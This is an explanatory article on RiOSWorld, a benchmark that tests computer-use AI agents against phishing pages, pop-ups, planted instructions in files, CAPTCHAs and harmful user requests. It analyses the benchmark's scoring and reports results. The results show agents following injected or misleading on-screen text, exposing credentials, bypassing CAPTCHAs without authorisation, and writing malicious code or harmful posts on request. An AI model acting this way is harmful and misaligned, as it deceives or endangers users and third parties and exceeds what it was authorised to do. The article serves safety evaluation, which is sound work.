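# RiOSWorld: a safety benchmark for AI agents that operate computers

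## What RiOSWorld is and how its tasks were built

RiOSWorld is a benchmark, a fixed set of automatically scored tasks, that tests how safely AI models operate a desktop computer. Each of its 492 tasks contains a danger, such as a phishing page that appears during browsing or a user who wants help with a fraud. Jingyi Yang, Shuai Shao, Dongrui Liu and Jing Shao built it at Shanghai AI Laboratory and partner universities. Their preprint, *RiOSWorld*, appeared on May 31, 2025. A revised version, which put some of the tasks under new headings, followed at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Figures and category names below follow the NeurIPS version unless the preprint is named.

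A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates a computer by reading the screen and issuing mouse and keyboard actions. After the user types an instruction, the model receives a screenshot, chooses a click or some keystrokes, and repeats this with each new screenshot until it marks the task as finished or runs out of steps. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Operator both work this way. The agent runs on a multimodal large language model, which takes in images as well as text and is often the same model that answers questions in a chat window.

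Developers train chat models to turn down harmful requests. Yang and colleagues ask whether that training carries over when the models operate a computer. It may not, for two reasons. In a chat, the model can read the harmful request in the conversation, but on a computer, the user can ask for something ordinary and the danger can appear on the screen several clicks later. The agent's actions are also harder to interpret. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) points out that most work on making agents both safe and useful has studied agents that call named software tools. The tool's name and arguments show what such an action does, while a click gives only a pair of screen coordinates.

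The position paper *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) takes this doubt further. It divides safe action into competence (did the agent do the task?), restraint (did it stay within the authority the user granted?) and resistance (did it reject control by an adversary?). According to the paper, the usual test of whether a model refuses or complies omits restraint and fails to separate competence from resistance, and more safety training based on that test can even make an agent less safe. RiOSWorld provides measurements, but only of how models behave when operating a computer. Yang and colleagues did not give the same models the same requests in a chat window, so a high failure rate on the desktop does not by itself show how much less safe the models are there than in chat.

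### The environment: OSWorld's virtual machine

Yang and colleagues built RiOSWorld on the software that Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) published with *OSWorld*, a set of 369 ordinary desktop tasks. OSWorld's tasks run on Ubuntu, a version of Linux, and mainly use eight programs, including the Chrome browser, the Thunderbird mail client, the VS Code editor and the LibreOffice spreadsheet.

Each task takes place in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs a real operating system and that the tester can reset to a saved state. If an agent deletes system files, it damages the virtual machine but not the tester's own computer, and the next agent still starts from the same desktop with the same files and windows open. The agent can still reach outside systems, because the virtual machine has a live internet connection, which the authors' conference slides, *RiOSWorld* (2025), list as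 a key feature.

Xie and colleagues describe a desktop task as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of a decision-maker that sees only part of its surroundings. At each step, the machine is in some state *s*, which includes every file, window and setting. The agent sees an observation *o*, here the instruction and the current screenshot, and picks an action *a*. A transition function *T* maps the pair (*s*, *a*) to the machine's next state. A reward function *R* scores, from 0 to 1, how far the agent achieved the user's goal. Yang and colleagues add a risk cost function *C*, also between 0 and 1, for whether the agent triggered the risk. Because *R* and *C* are separate, the benchmark can register harm whether or not the agent completes the task.

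### The five parts of a task file

Every task is a structured text file with five parts. The first is the instruction, the sentence that the user has supposedly typed.

The second part is the starting setup, which downloads files, opens programs or websites, logs in to a mail account and arranges the windows. Xie and colleagues designed OSWorld this way because people often want help halfway through their work, with several programs already open, and a test that always began from an empty desktop would miss those situations.

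The third part, which has no equivalent in OSWorld's task files, introduces a threat while the agent is working. An outside program starts and displays a pop-up, a fake password request or a CAPTCHA. Yang and colleagues call this a dynamic threat. Many tasks have none because the danger is present from the start.

The last two parts are checks. The first comes from OSWorld and measures task success. It saves or reopens files where necessary, inspects the machine and computes the reward. The second checks after each step for a sign that the risky outcome has occurred, such as a click inside a certain area of the screen or a harmful file in a certain folder. For another measure of risk, a language model reads the record of the agent's behaviour and judges whether the agent tried to take the risky action.

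A pop-up task might instruct the agent to make a routine change in a program that the setup has opened. Partway through, a pop-up covers part of the window. The success check tests whether the agent made the change, and the risk check independently tests whether it clicked on the pop-up.

### Thirteen categories of risk

Yang and colleagues sort the tasks first by where the risk comes from. Environmental risks appear on the screen while the agent carries out an instruction, and user-originated risks come from what the user asks for or gives the agent. The benchmark has 254 environmental tasks in six categories and 238 user-originated tasks in seven.

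| Source | Category | Tasks | What the agent may do | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Phishing Web | 56 | Work on a fake website as if it were real | Static |
| Environment | Phishing Email | 32 | Act on the content of a deceptive email | Dynamic |
| Environment | Pop-ups/Ads | 50 | Click on something unrelated to the task | Dynamic |
| Environment | reCAPTCHA | 33 | Try to get past a test against bots without the user's permission | Dynamic |
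| Environment | Account Fraud | 33 | Give an account name and password to a false request | Dynamic |
| Environment | Induced Text | 50 | Follow misleading text on the screen | Dynamic |
| User | Web Over-Trust | 21 | Download from an untrustworthy source | Static |
| User | Social Media Ethics | 30 | Post misinformation or discriminatory remarks | Static |
| User | Software Misusage | 72 | Use image-editing or office software for deception or crime | Static |
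| User | Note Injection | 23 | Carry out harmful instructions contained in a file | Static |
| User | Harmful OS Operation | 30 | Run a damaging system command without checking | Static |
| User | Malicious Code | 24 | Write code for a discriminatory or illegal purpose | Static |
| User | Privacy Leakage | 38 | Expose personal data or credentials | Static |

RiOSWorld labels 198 of its 492 tasks as having a dynamic threat, all of them environmental. The labelling is slightly inconsistent, since the table lists Phishing Web as static but the text includes phishing links among the dangers that outside programs launch.

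The reCAPTCHA tasks differ from the other five environmental categories, in which something on the screen misleads the agent and the user is the likely victim. A reCAPTCHA is a legitimate safeguard, and an agent that tries to solve one breaks a rule to the website's detriment. Yang and colleagues count this as a risk because automated attempts undermine a barrier meant to stop bots. Whether an attempt counts as harm in a given case depends on what the user has authorised, so these tasks concern the agent's restraint more than its resistance to an attacker.

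The seven user-originated categories differ between the two versions of the paper. In the preprint, Yang and colleagues sorted the 238 tasks mostly by application: Web (42 tasks), Social Media (30), Office (22), File I/O (23), OS Operation (30), Code (41) and Multimedia (50). For the NeurIPS version, they regrouped the tasks by type of harm. They merged Office and Multimedia into Software Misusage, now the largest category in the benchmark. They moved the privacy tasks from Web and Code to a new category, Privacy Leakage, and the remaining tasks became Web Over-Trust and Malicious Code. The totals match, with 83 tasks in Web and Code and 83 in the three categories that replaced them. File I/O, OS Operation and Social Media were only renamed, and their task counts stayed the same.

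The newer grouping makes more sense for a safety test, because a leaked password is the same harm whether it leaks through a browser or a code editor. But Software Misusage still groups different harms together, such as a doctored image and an extortion letter, because the agent makes both with ordinary software. Because the categories changed, the preprint's results for Web or Code do not correspond to any single category in the NeurIPS paper.

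Note Injection is close to the boundary between the two sources of risk. In these 23 tasks, the user tells the agent to open a file and follow its instructions, which are harmful. Yang and colleagues define the category to include both files that somebody altered by mistake and files in which an attacker planted text. When an attacker planted the text, the user is innocent and the agent faces much the same problem as in Induced Text, where a stranger's words look like instructions. The tasks are classified as user risks because the user gave the agent the file. Classifying tasks by who intends harm would move at least some of them to the other category. If all 23 moved, there would be 215 user-risk tasks and 277 in the other category.

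Sorting by channel also groups users with very different purposes. Three of the user-originated categories, Social Media Ethics, Software Misusage and Malicious Code (126 tasks), mostly involve users who want the agent to do something wrong. Web Over-Trust, Harmful OS Operation and Privacy Leakage (89 tasks) include many users who are merely careless, though some want pirated software. A sensible agent would refuse to help with a fraud. It would warn a careless user or ask for confirmation, and then perhaps go ahead. It would ignore text planted in a tampered file and finish the rest of the job. A single failure rate for "user-originated risk" averages over all of these cases.

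### Where the tasks came from

Yang and colleagues took material for the tasks from their own ideas, earlier benchmarks, and the answers of a language model they prompted. Their citation for that model is to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they also test as an agent and use to judge the agents' intentions. They do not report how many tasks began as the model's suggestions.

RiOSWorld reuses OSWorld's ordinary instructions for four of its environmental categories: Pop-ups/Ads, reCAPTCHA, Account Fraud and Induced Text. In these 166 tasks, the user asks for something harmless and the danger comes only from what is on the screen. This choice is deliberate and sound, because an instruction written for a safety test can reveal that it is a test or push the agent towards the trap, and either would make it less clear what the task measures. The 88 phishing tasks use instructions written for RiOSWorld.

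*OSGuard* (2026), a later benchmark, applies the same idea to 45 tasks and also requires that the agent be able to complete the original OSWorld task. Yang and colleagues do not report such a requirement. Without it, an agent can look safe just because it got stuck before the danger became relevant.

RiOSWorld also inherits faults from the OSWorld instructions it borrowed. The research group Epoch AI reviewed OSWorld task by task and found serious errors in about 10 percent, along with many ambiguous instructions. About another 10 percent of the tasks depend on live websites, so their difficulty can change even when the benchmark doesn't. Epoch AI reviewed a version that OSWorld's developers had already repaired. The project page, *OSWorld*, dates the main repair to July 28, 2025, two months after the RiOSWorld preprint, so RiOSWorld must have been built from the unrepaired set. Confusing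 instructions distort measurements of success more than measurements of risk, since an agent can click on a pop-up whether or not it understands its task. They still add noise to the risk measurements, because a confused agent may visit places that a competent one never would.

The borrowed tasks are also short. According to Epoch AI, most OSWorld tasks can be done in fewer than ten actions. *OSWorld2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced a successor with 108 much longer tasks, which Epoch AI says take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each. An agent that works for that long has many more chances to encounter a threat than one that only has to change a setting.

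Yang and colleagues give the share of their own material as 0.81, which is a share of table cells rather than tasks. The table has a row for each of the 13 categories and columns for the instruction, environment configuration, inspiration and evaluation script. They marked 42 of the 52 cells "ours". Each category has equal weight in this calculation, though one has 72 tasks and another has 21. Counted by task, their own share of the instructions is 326 of 492, or about 66 percent. They marked every evaluation script as their own. The outside influences in the other columns were OSWorld, SafeArena (a benchmark of harmful requests to web agents) and an earlier study of pop-up attacks.

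Building the tasks took two months and about 1,440 person-hours, or roughly three hours per task. The two student authors stepped through each task by hand, checked that the machine was in the right state and verified the results. Yang and colleagues say this labour is the main limit on the benchmark's size. A language model can generate question-and-answer items in bulk, but each RiOSWorld task needs a working desktop, a danger that agents actually run into and an explicit rule for detecting when they do. According to the slides, the 492 tasks cover 31 topics. That count seems to come from a map of the instructions' wording, so it reflects the variety of user requests rather than threats.

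### What the selection of tasks does to the results

Yang and colleagues also selected tasks manually. They ran each candidate several times, kept those that often triggered the risk, and dropped those that seldom did unless they considered them representative. They made the risk easier to trigger in some tasks, which they do not list, because agents at the time were weak at OSWorld's ordinary tasks. In 2024, the best model that Xie and colleagues tested completed 12.24 percent of OSWorld's tasks, compared with 72.36 percent for people.

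This policy is reasonable for a stress test, since three hours of work on a task that no agent ever fails would yield little information. But it changes the meaning of the benchmark's headline statistic, the unsafe rate. This is the share of trajectories (full records of an agent's steps on one task) that contain at least one unsafe step. As a hypothetical example, suppose an agent acts unsafely in 20 percent of its runs on 500 candidate tasks and in 80 percent of its runs on another 500. Its unsafe rate over all 1,000 tasks is 50 percent. If the builders discard the first 500, the same agent's unsafe rate rises to 80 percent.

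Ordinary use is further away still. To a first approximation, the chance that an agent causes harm on a given job is the chance that the job contains a danger, multiplied by the chance that the agent acts unsafely when it does:

P(harm) = P(danger) × P(unsafe action | danger)

The first factor, the chance that a task contains a danger, is 1 in RiOSWorld because every task is designed to include one. It is far smaller in everyday computer use, and the benchmark doesn't measure it there. RiOSWorld does measure the second factor, the chance that an agent acts unsafely when a danger is present, but the selection of tasks probably raises it. An unsafe rate of 60 percent would therefore not mean that an agent does harm in six out of ten jobs, or even in six out of ten encounters with a typical phishing page.

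Comparisons between agents are more reliable, since all of them face the same tasks. But Yang and colleagues do not name the agent or agents they used for the repeated trial runs. If one model did most of that screening, the remaining tasks are ones on which that model in particular tended to go wrong, and its score will look worse than it should compared with the scores of models not used in the screening.

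## How an agent is run and scored

Once the task is set up, the software sends the agent the user's instruction and a screenshot of 1920 by 1080 pixels. The agent replies with Python code that moves the mouse, clicks or types, and the software runs the code and sends a new screenshot. The agent can also reply with one of three special codes to wait, report that the task is impossible, or report that it has finished. A run lasts at most 15 steps. Each reply counts as one step even if it contains several actions, so an agent can fill in a form and submit it without seeing the screen in between.

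Yang and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which makes a model choose its most probable next word instead of sampling among likely ones. This reduces variation between runs, though timing and live web pages can still make them differ. Their results tables give single percentages without error bars. In a category of 33 tasks, one task changes the score by three percentage points.

Yang and colleagues also set the agent's memory window to one step, whereas the original OSWorld tests gave agents the three most recent steps. They found that agents with a longer memory became confused and reacted to dangers from earlier screenshots that were no longer there. But with a one-step window, an agent can't compare a suspicious page with one it saw several steps before, or remember that the same click has already failed. In a sample run on the project page, an agent clicks the same logo on a fake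 website four times. Yang and colleagues also tried adding a text description of the screen's elements, or numbered marks on the screenshot. Both made testing slower and more expensive and hardly changed how often agents triggered the risks, so most runs used plain screenshots.

The system prompt, the standing instructions that an agent receives with every task, comes from OSWorld. It discourages the agent from declaring a task impossible and urges it to try its best. It includes the computer's password and permits the agent to use it for administrator commands. The agent must reply with only a short reflection followed by code. The prompt gives no advice about safety.

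Such a prompt suits a capability test, but in a safety test it pushes the agent towards going ahead with the task. The closest an agent can come to a formal refusal is to return the code for an impossible task, which the prompt discourages. The agent has no code for asking the user a question. It can put a warning in its reflection, but nobody answers, and the next message is another screenshot with a request for the next step.

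### Checking whether the risky outcome occurred

Risk goal completion depends on small programs that Yang and colleagues wrote almost task by task. After each step, a program extracts something from the machine or from the agent's reply and compares it with the risky outcome. Depending on the task, it looks for:

- a click on a certain area of the screen
- a risky keyboard shortcut
- a certain web address in the browser
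- a pattern of text in the agent's reply
- a harmful file in a certain folder
- a phishing email that the agent has forwarded

These checks always give the same verdict on the same record, but some measure actual harm more directly than others. A harmful file in the downloads folder is a real change to the machine. The text check examines the agent's reply, so it can count an offensive post that never reached the website. The click check partly measures how accurately the agent clicks. Yang and colleagues report that agents often try to close a pop-up, miss the small "X" and click the advertisement, which counts as a completed risk. Fixed rules can also miss harm if an agent saves the harmful file in an unexpected folder or words the offensive post in an unexpected way.

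### Judging whether the agent tried

Risk goal intention measures whether an agent tries to do something risky, even if it fails. Failed attempts matter because agents in 2025 were clumsy, and one that tries to download malware but misses the button will be unsafe once it can click more accurately. The LLM judge, GPT-4o, reads the agent's reply, including any reflection and code comments, and answers a yes-or-no question about the type of risk being tested.

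Yang and colleagues wrote 15 prompts for the 13 categories, with two each for Software Misusage and Privacy Leakage. The prompts for environmental risks are only a few sentences long because the dangers within each category are much alike. Most prompts for user-originated risks are longer. An agent that doesn't refuse a harmful request usually starts on the task, and the researchers found it hard to tell from a half-finished task whether the agent had noticed the danger. These prompts therefore describe particular dangers and what counts as enough caution, such as a clear warning or a refusal.

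### From flagged steps to an unsafe rate

Both measures use the same formula:

unsafe rate = (trajectories with at least one unsafe step ÷ all trajectories) × 100%

Suppose an agent attempts five tasks and takes ten steps on each, and the judge flags one step in each of three trajectories. Only 3 of the 50 steps, or 6 percent, are flagged, but the unsafe rate is 60 percent because three of the five trajectories contain a flagged step. A trajectory with one flagged step counts the same as one with ten, and it still counts as unsafe if the agent notices its mistake and backs out.

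This rule makes sense for harms that take a single action, such as sending a password to a thief. It also magnifies the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flags a harmless step with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* steps is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 2 percent and 15 steps, that is about 26 percent. Real errors probably cluster in certain tasks, which would lower the figure, but longer trajectories still give the judge more chances to be wrong.

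The number of trajectories in the formula does not always equal the number of tasks. Account Fraud has 33 tasks, but GPT-4o's main intention rate for that category is 82.1 percent, which fits 23 out of 28 and no whole number out of 33. Its completion rate there, 15.2 percent, fits 5 out of 33. Yang and colleagues appear to have scored intention on fewer trajectories than completion, and they do not explain why.

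### Does the intention measure capture intention?

In two categories, the judge's criteria cover more behaviour than the category's name suggests. The prompt for pop-ups tells the judge to count any click on a pop-up as unsafe, including an attempt to close it. In their comments on a sample run, Yang and colleagues say that an agent sometimes tries to close a pop-up because it recognises that the pop-up is irrelevant. That agent gets the same score as one that believes the advertisement and clicks "OK".

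There is a case for strict scoring, because the close button on a malicious pop-up can itself trigger an attack. *MirrorGuard*, a 2026 paper on a defence for computer-use agents, reports that an unprotected agent set off malware by trying to dismiss a fake system upgrade. Still, closing a pop-up is poor evidence that the agent intended anything risky.

The Account Fraud prompt tests only whether the agent is trying to click or type on a login page, not whether it checked that the page was genuine or whether the user had authorised a login. In the published sample, the user has given the agent an account name and password for an ordinary errand, so logging in somewhere is part of the job. The agent's mistake is to trust a forged page, which the prompt doesn't test for separately.

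Other prompts fit their categories better. For Induced Text, the judge looks for an intention to click where the misleading text directs, which is close to what it means to be misled. The Note Injection prompt is the most carefully written of the set. It counts the agent as unsafe only if the agent moves towards carrying out the harmful instructions without identifying the danger, asking for separate confirmation or refusing, so opening or reading the harmful file isn't enough.

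Many of the prompts also combine the agent's intention with whether it recognised the danger. Yang and colleagues put "lack of risk awareness" and "risk goal intention" under one label on their conference slides. But someone who types a password into a forged page doesn't know about the fraud and intends only to log in. An agent can therefore have a high intention rate because it was deceived or careless, as well as because it was willing to do harm.

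It is also hard for an agent to show awareness of a risk in this set-up. The agents' replies in the published samples are mostly code, with short comments about what each click is for. An agent that noticed a warning sign and went ahead would often leave the same record as one that noticed nothing. The judge therefore probably sometimes marks an agent as unaware only because it didn't mention the risk, and an agent that explained more would probably score better for the same clicks. This is an inference from the prompts and samples, since Yang and colleagues did not test agents with more room to explain themselves.

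*MirrorGuard* describes a similar problem in its tests on RiOSWorld and another safety benchmark, OS-Harm. An agent ran a read-only command to inspect a folder, and one of the two benchmarks (the paper does not specify which) penalised it for showing too little caution.

In the reverse case, the programmed check finds a completed risk where the judge found no intention. Yang and colleagues put the share of such cases at 4.69 percent and suggest that these agents knew of the danger but failed to avoid it. A misplaced click or an oversight by the judge would produce the same result.

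### How much the judge's prompt matters

Yang and colleagues tested their judge by changing its prompt and scoring the agents again. They varied whether the prompt asked about intention as well as awareness, whether it included worked examples, and whether the judge saw screenshots. These are the intention rates for GPT-4o as the agent, in percent:

| Judge asks about | Examples | Screenshots | Account Fraud | Note Injection | Average, 13 categories |
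|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness and intention | Yes | No | 42.7 | 69.6 | 85.1 |
| Awareness and intention | Yes | Yes | 42.9 | 69.6 | 86.5 |
| Awareness only | Yes | No | 42.9 | 95.2 | 89.9 |
| Awareness only | Yes | Yes | 42.9 | 91.3 | 88.4 |
| Awareness and intention | No | No | 82.1 | 100 | 90.3 |
| Awareness and intention | No | Yes | 53.6 | 100 | 90.5 |

RiOSWorld concludes that the choice of prompt has a relatively minor effect, and the printed averages support this, differing by at most 5.4 points across the six designs. Those averages match the preprint's, although some of the categories changed. Recalculated from the NeurIPS rows, they range from 84.0 to 90.5 percent. But the average varies little partly because four categories have the same rate under all six designs, two of them at 100 percent.

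Rates for individual categories can change a lot. The Account Fraud rate nearly doubles, from 42.7 to 82.1 percent, when the examples are removed and the judge sees only text. That 39-point rise is slightly larger than the gap between the lowest and highest of the ten main models in this category. It also conflicts with the remark by Yang and colleagues that examples make little difference for environmental risks. Adding screenshots lowers the rate to 53.6 percent. The researchers acknowledge this exception and explain that the judge needs the image to see where on the page the agent means to click or type.

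For Note Injection, the rate rises from 69.6 to 100 percent without examples. An awareness-only prompt also raises it, and the authors show why with a step in which the agent only opens a note in a text editor. The awareness-only judge marks the step unsafe, while the judge that also considers intention marks it safe. The authors call the unsafe verdict unreasonable, which is a good argument for including intention in the prompt.

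The main results don't consistently match any one of the six prompt designs. For GPT-4o, they use the highest of the six Account Fraud rates but the lowest of the six Note Injection rates, so the choice of prompts doesn't shift every category's rate in the same direction. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the Note Injection rate ranges from 43.5 to 87.0 percent across the six designs, but the main table gives 34.8 percent. Yang and colleagues do not explain the difference.

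A judge whose verdicts never changed with the prompt could still be consistently wrong. Researchers usually check for this by having people grade a sample of the same trajectories and comparing their grades with the judge's. Yang and colleagues report no such comparison.

Other researchers have also compared their judges with human graders. For *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), a study of agents that change through their own experience, doctoral students with safety expertise graded the same cases as the judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one experiment, the students and the judge disagreed on at most 2 of 40 cases for each model. In another, with 25 cases for each of two models, Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.72 and 0.82.

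A closer parallel is *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), which also uses GPT-4o to judge computer-use agents. It compares the judge's verdicts with human experts' verdicts on 250 tasks for two agents, and reports precision and recall, which separate false alarms from missed dangers. It uses no judge for its 50 pop-up tasks because the click position shows whether the attack succeeded. RiOSWorld already records click positions for its completion measure, so its pop-up results can be interpreted the same way, without the judge's rule about closing pop-ups.

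## What the tests found

Yang and colleagues tested ten general-purpose models released in 2024 and early 2025. Seven came from OpenAI (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1), Google (Gemini 2.0 Pro and an experimental Gemini 2.5 Pro) and Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). The other three, Alibaba's Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL and Meta's Llama 3.2, have openly published weights.

On average, the judge found a risky intention in 84.93 percent of runs, and the programmed checks found a completed risk in 59.64 percent. Environmental risks had an intention rate of 89.12 percent and a completion rate of 60.29 percent, compared with 81.33 and 59.07 percent for user-originated risks. Nearly all of the gap in intention rates between the two groups comes from Note Injection, a category of 23 tasks. Without it, the average intention rate for user-originated risks would be 88 to 90 percent,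 depending on the version of the paper.

These results describe an earlier generation of models. The best model in the original 2024 tests completed 12.24 percent of OSWorld's ordinary tasks, while Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0 percent on the repaired set. The safety problem remains despite this improvement. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* reports that attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the agents it tested in 2026.

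### Results by category

The table gives the averages Yang and colleagues reported for the ten models, in percent, with the range of completion rates. Two of the reported completion averages are more than three points below the average of the models' individual results, so each is followed by the recalculated figure in brackets.

| Category | Intention | Completion | Lowest and highest completion |
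|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing Web | 99.2 | 83.7 | 73.2 (Llama 3.2) to 95.8 (Gemini 2.0 Pro) |
| Phishing Email | 95.8 | 41.0 | 21.4 (Llama 3.2) to 65.6 (Claude 3.7) |
| Pop-ups/Ads | 90.3 | 57.2 | 14.0 (GPT-4.1) to 83.7 (Claude 3.7) |
| reCAPTCHA | 74.6 | 37.5 | 21.9 (GPT-4o mini) to 70.0 (Llama 3.2) |
| Account Fraud | 84.9 | 20.5 (23.8) | 9.1 (Claude 3.5) to 69.7 (Llama 3.2) |
| Induced Text | 89.8 | 88.9 | 68.8 (Qwen2.5-VL) to 100 (four models) |
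| Web Over-Trust | 86.2 | 81.0 | 47.6 (Qwen2.5-VL) to 100 (Qwen2-VL) |
| Social Media Ethics | 87.7 | 21.5 | 13.3 (both Qwen models) to 30.0 (two models) |
| Software Misusage | 82.4 | 51.6 | 8.5 (Qwen2.5-VL) to 94.3 (GPT-4o) |
| Note Injection | 41.1 | 33.3 | 4.4 (Llama 3.2) to 69.6 (GPT-4o mini) |
| Harmful OS Operation | 91.3 | 84.0 | 73.3 (GPT-4o mini) to 93.3 (GPT-4.1) |
| Malicious Code | 93.8 | 87.1 | 45.8 (Qwen2.5-VL) to 100 (three models) |
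| Privacy Leakage | 97.8 | 58.8 (71.6) | 18.4 (Qwen2-VL) to 94.7 (GPT-4o mini) |

Phishing websites fooled almost every agent almost every time. Eight of the ten models had an intention rate of 100 percent. Yang and colleagues write that agents typically ignored the browser's "Not secure" label and carried on. The category is also hard to pass because the forged page is there from the start, so an agent that makes any progress on its instruction will probably click or type on it. To avoid an unsafe verdict, the agent has to notice the forgery and act on it within its short reply.

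For Induced Text, the two rates are almost equal. Following the misleading text takes a single click, and the text specifies where to click, so an agent that tries has little chance of failing. Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.2 all completed the risky action in every scored run.

Account Fraud shows the opposite pattern. The judge counts any attempt to click or type on the login page, but the harm occurs only when the agent exposes an account name and password, which generally takes several accurate actions. Eight of the models exposed them in 9 to 21 percent of runs. The exceptions were GPT-4o mini, at 51.5 percent, and Llama 3.2, at 69.7 percent. GPT-4o mini is smaller than GPT-4o, which exposed them in 15.2 percent of runs, so general ability alone does not explain the differences between models.

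The gap in Social Media Ethics is just as wide, but all ten models have low completion rates, between 13.3 and 30.0 percent. Posting a message also takes several steps, and the programmed check can miss an offensive post with unexpected wording. Since ten quite different models all score this low, the check or the task design is probably part of the reason.

Note Injection is the only category with an average intention rate below 70 percent. The three OpenAI models did worst, with intention rates between 65.2 and 91.3 percent, while the other seven ranged from 4.4 to 41.7 percent. Fewer than half of the runs showed a risky intention, which contradicts Yang and colleagues' claim that only a minority of agents recognised the danger in the files and that most carried out the harmful instructions. Llama 3.2's 4.4 percent could come from good judgment or from not reaching the instructions in the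 file. For six models, the intention and completion rates were identical, which suggests that agents that tried to follow a harmful note usually succeeded.

### No model is safest throughout

Averaging each model's results over the six environmental and seven user-originated categories gives the following rates, in percent:

| Model | Intention, environment | Intention, user | Completion, environment | Completion, user |
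|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.8 | 86.4 | 55.5 | 72.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 92.9 | 90.6 | 63.7 | 75.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.7 | 91.5 | 40.4 | 57.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 98.4 | 85.0 | 58.2 | 66.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.3 | 83.1 | 59.6 | 63.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.2 | 72.1 | 50.6 | 57.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0 | 86.0 | 63.0 | 70.6 |
| Qwen2-VL | 88.7 | 80.8 | 45.4 | 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 90.6 | 78.3 | 49.6 | 38.9 |
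| Llama 3.2 | 88.7 | 73.8 | 67.7 | 58.5 |

The lowest rate in each of the four columns belongs to a different model. GPT-4.1 has the lowest completion rate for environmental risks but the highest intention rate for user-originated ones. Llama 3.2 has the lowest completion rate in three individual categories and the highest, or joint highest, in four.

Newer models were not consistently safer. GPT-4.1 completed fewer risks than GPT-4o, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet from both sources. Much of the difference between the two Claude models comes from Software Misusage, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an intention rate of 43.1 percent, the lowest of the ten models, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 87.2 percent.

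The pop-up results show that the intention rate can be a poor predictor of the outcome. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had similar intention rates (96.0 and 91.8 percent), but GPT-4.1 completed the risk in 14.0 percent of runs and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 83.7 percent. The judge counts attempts to close a pop-up, so GPT-4.1 may have hit the close button more often. This is a guess, because Yang and colleagues do not separate clicks on the close button from clicks on the advertisement.

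### Two specialised agents

For the NeurIPS version, Yang and colleagues added two agents with special training in computer use: OpenAI's Operator and UI-TARS-72B-DPO, from ByteDance's Seed research group. Each cell gives the intention rate and then the completion rate, in percent:

| Category | Operator | UI-TARS |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing Web | 83.3 / 60.0 | 58.3 / 58.3 |
| Phishing Email | 100 / 50.0 | 100 / 41.7 |
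| Pop-ups/Ads | 22.2 / 22.2 | 13.0 / 13.0 |
| reCAPTCHA | 14.3 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Account Fraud | 0 / 0 | 42.9 / 7.1 |
| Induced Text | 70.0 / 70.0 | 14.0 / 9.1 |
| Web Over-Trust | 72.7 / 27.3 | 47.6 / 47.6 |
| Social Media Ethics | 100 / 20.0 | 82.6 / 4.3 |
| Software Misusage | 91.7 / 5.6 | 80.5 / 52.8 |
| Note Injection | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Harmful OS Operation | 33.3 / 33.3 | 26.3 / 26.3 |
| Malicious Code | 83.3 / 25.0 | 91.7 / 91.7 |
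| Privacy Leakage | 86.9 / 26.1 | 74.9 / 57.0 |

With each category weighted equally, Operator's average completion rate was about 34 percent for environmental risks and 20 percent for user-originated ones. UI-TARS averaged about 22 and 40 percent. The ten general models averaged 55 and 61 percent on the same basis, so both specialised agents did much better overall. But both had an intention rate of 100 percent for phishing emails, and UI-TARS wrote malicious code slightly more often than the average general model.

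Lower rates could mean that an agent is more careful or that it is less able to finish what it starts. Operator's results contain signs of both. Its intention rate was zero for Account Fraud and Note Injection, and 14.3 percent for reCAPTCHA. Clicking errors can't explain those figures, because the judge counts failed attempts too. Operator was also capable for its time, with a success rate of 38.1 percent on the ordinary OSWorld tasks of Xie and colleagues, about three times that of the best model in the 2024 tests. But an agent can still score zero if it never reaches the danger, and RiOSWorld's limit of 15 steps makes that more likely. Some agents with similar OSWorld scores had 50 or 100 steps.

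Operator had intention rates between 83 and 100 percent on Social Media Ethics, Software Misusage, Malicious Code and Privacy Leakage, but completion rates between 6 and 26 percent. In most of these runs, it seems to have started on the harmful request without finishing it, so caution is a poor explanation for the low completion rates. It may have run out of steps, made a mistake, paused for a confirmation that never came, or caused harm that the programmed check missed. Yang and colleagues do not analyse these failures or describe how they connected Operator to the benchmark.

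Success rates on the users' ordinary requests would help show whether an agent is avoiding risks or is just unable to act. An agent that changes the right setting and leaves the pop-up alone is both capable and safe, but one that leaves the pop-up alone without changing the setting may just be stuck. RiOSWorld checks for task success, but Yang and colleagues don't report those results for any of the twelve agents.

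### How often risky attempts failed

Yang and colleagues write that 64.59 percent of agents with a risky intention failed to carry it out, but this figure is impossible given their own totals. They take it as a sign that agents still had trouble operating a computer.

If 64.59 percent of the runs with a risky intention had failed, the other 35.41 percent would have succeeded. Runs with a risky intention were 84.93 percent of the total, so the successful ones would make up

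0.3541 × 84.93% ≈ 30.1%

of all runs. The overall completion rate was 59.64 percent, so the remaining 29.6 percent would have to be runs that completed the risk without any risky intention. Only 15.07 percent of all runs had no risky intention.

The correct reading reverses the condition. On their conference slides, Yang and colleagues give a probability of about 60 percent that an agent had a risky intention when it did not complete the risk. The 64.59 percent is therefore a share of the uncompleted runs. The 4.69 percent of cases with completion but no intention is probably a share of the completed runs, since the paper's chart also divides the runs by completion first. Out of 1,000 runs, these percentages give:

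| | Risk completed | Risk not completed |
|---|---|---|
| Risky intention | 568 | 261 |
| No risky intention | 28 | 143 |

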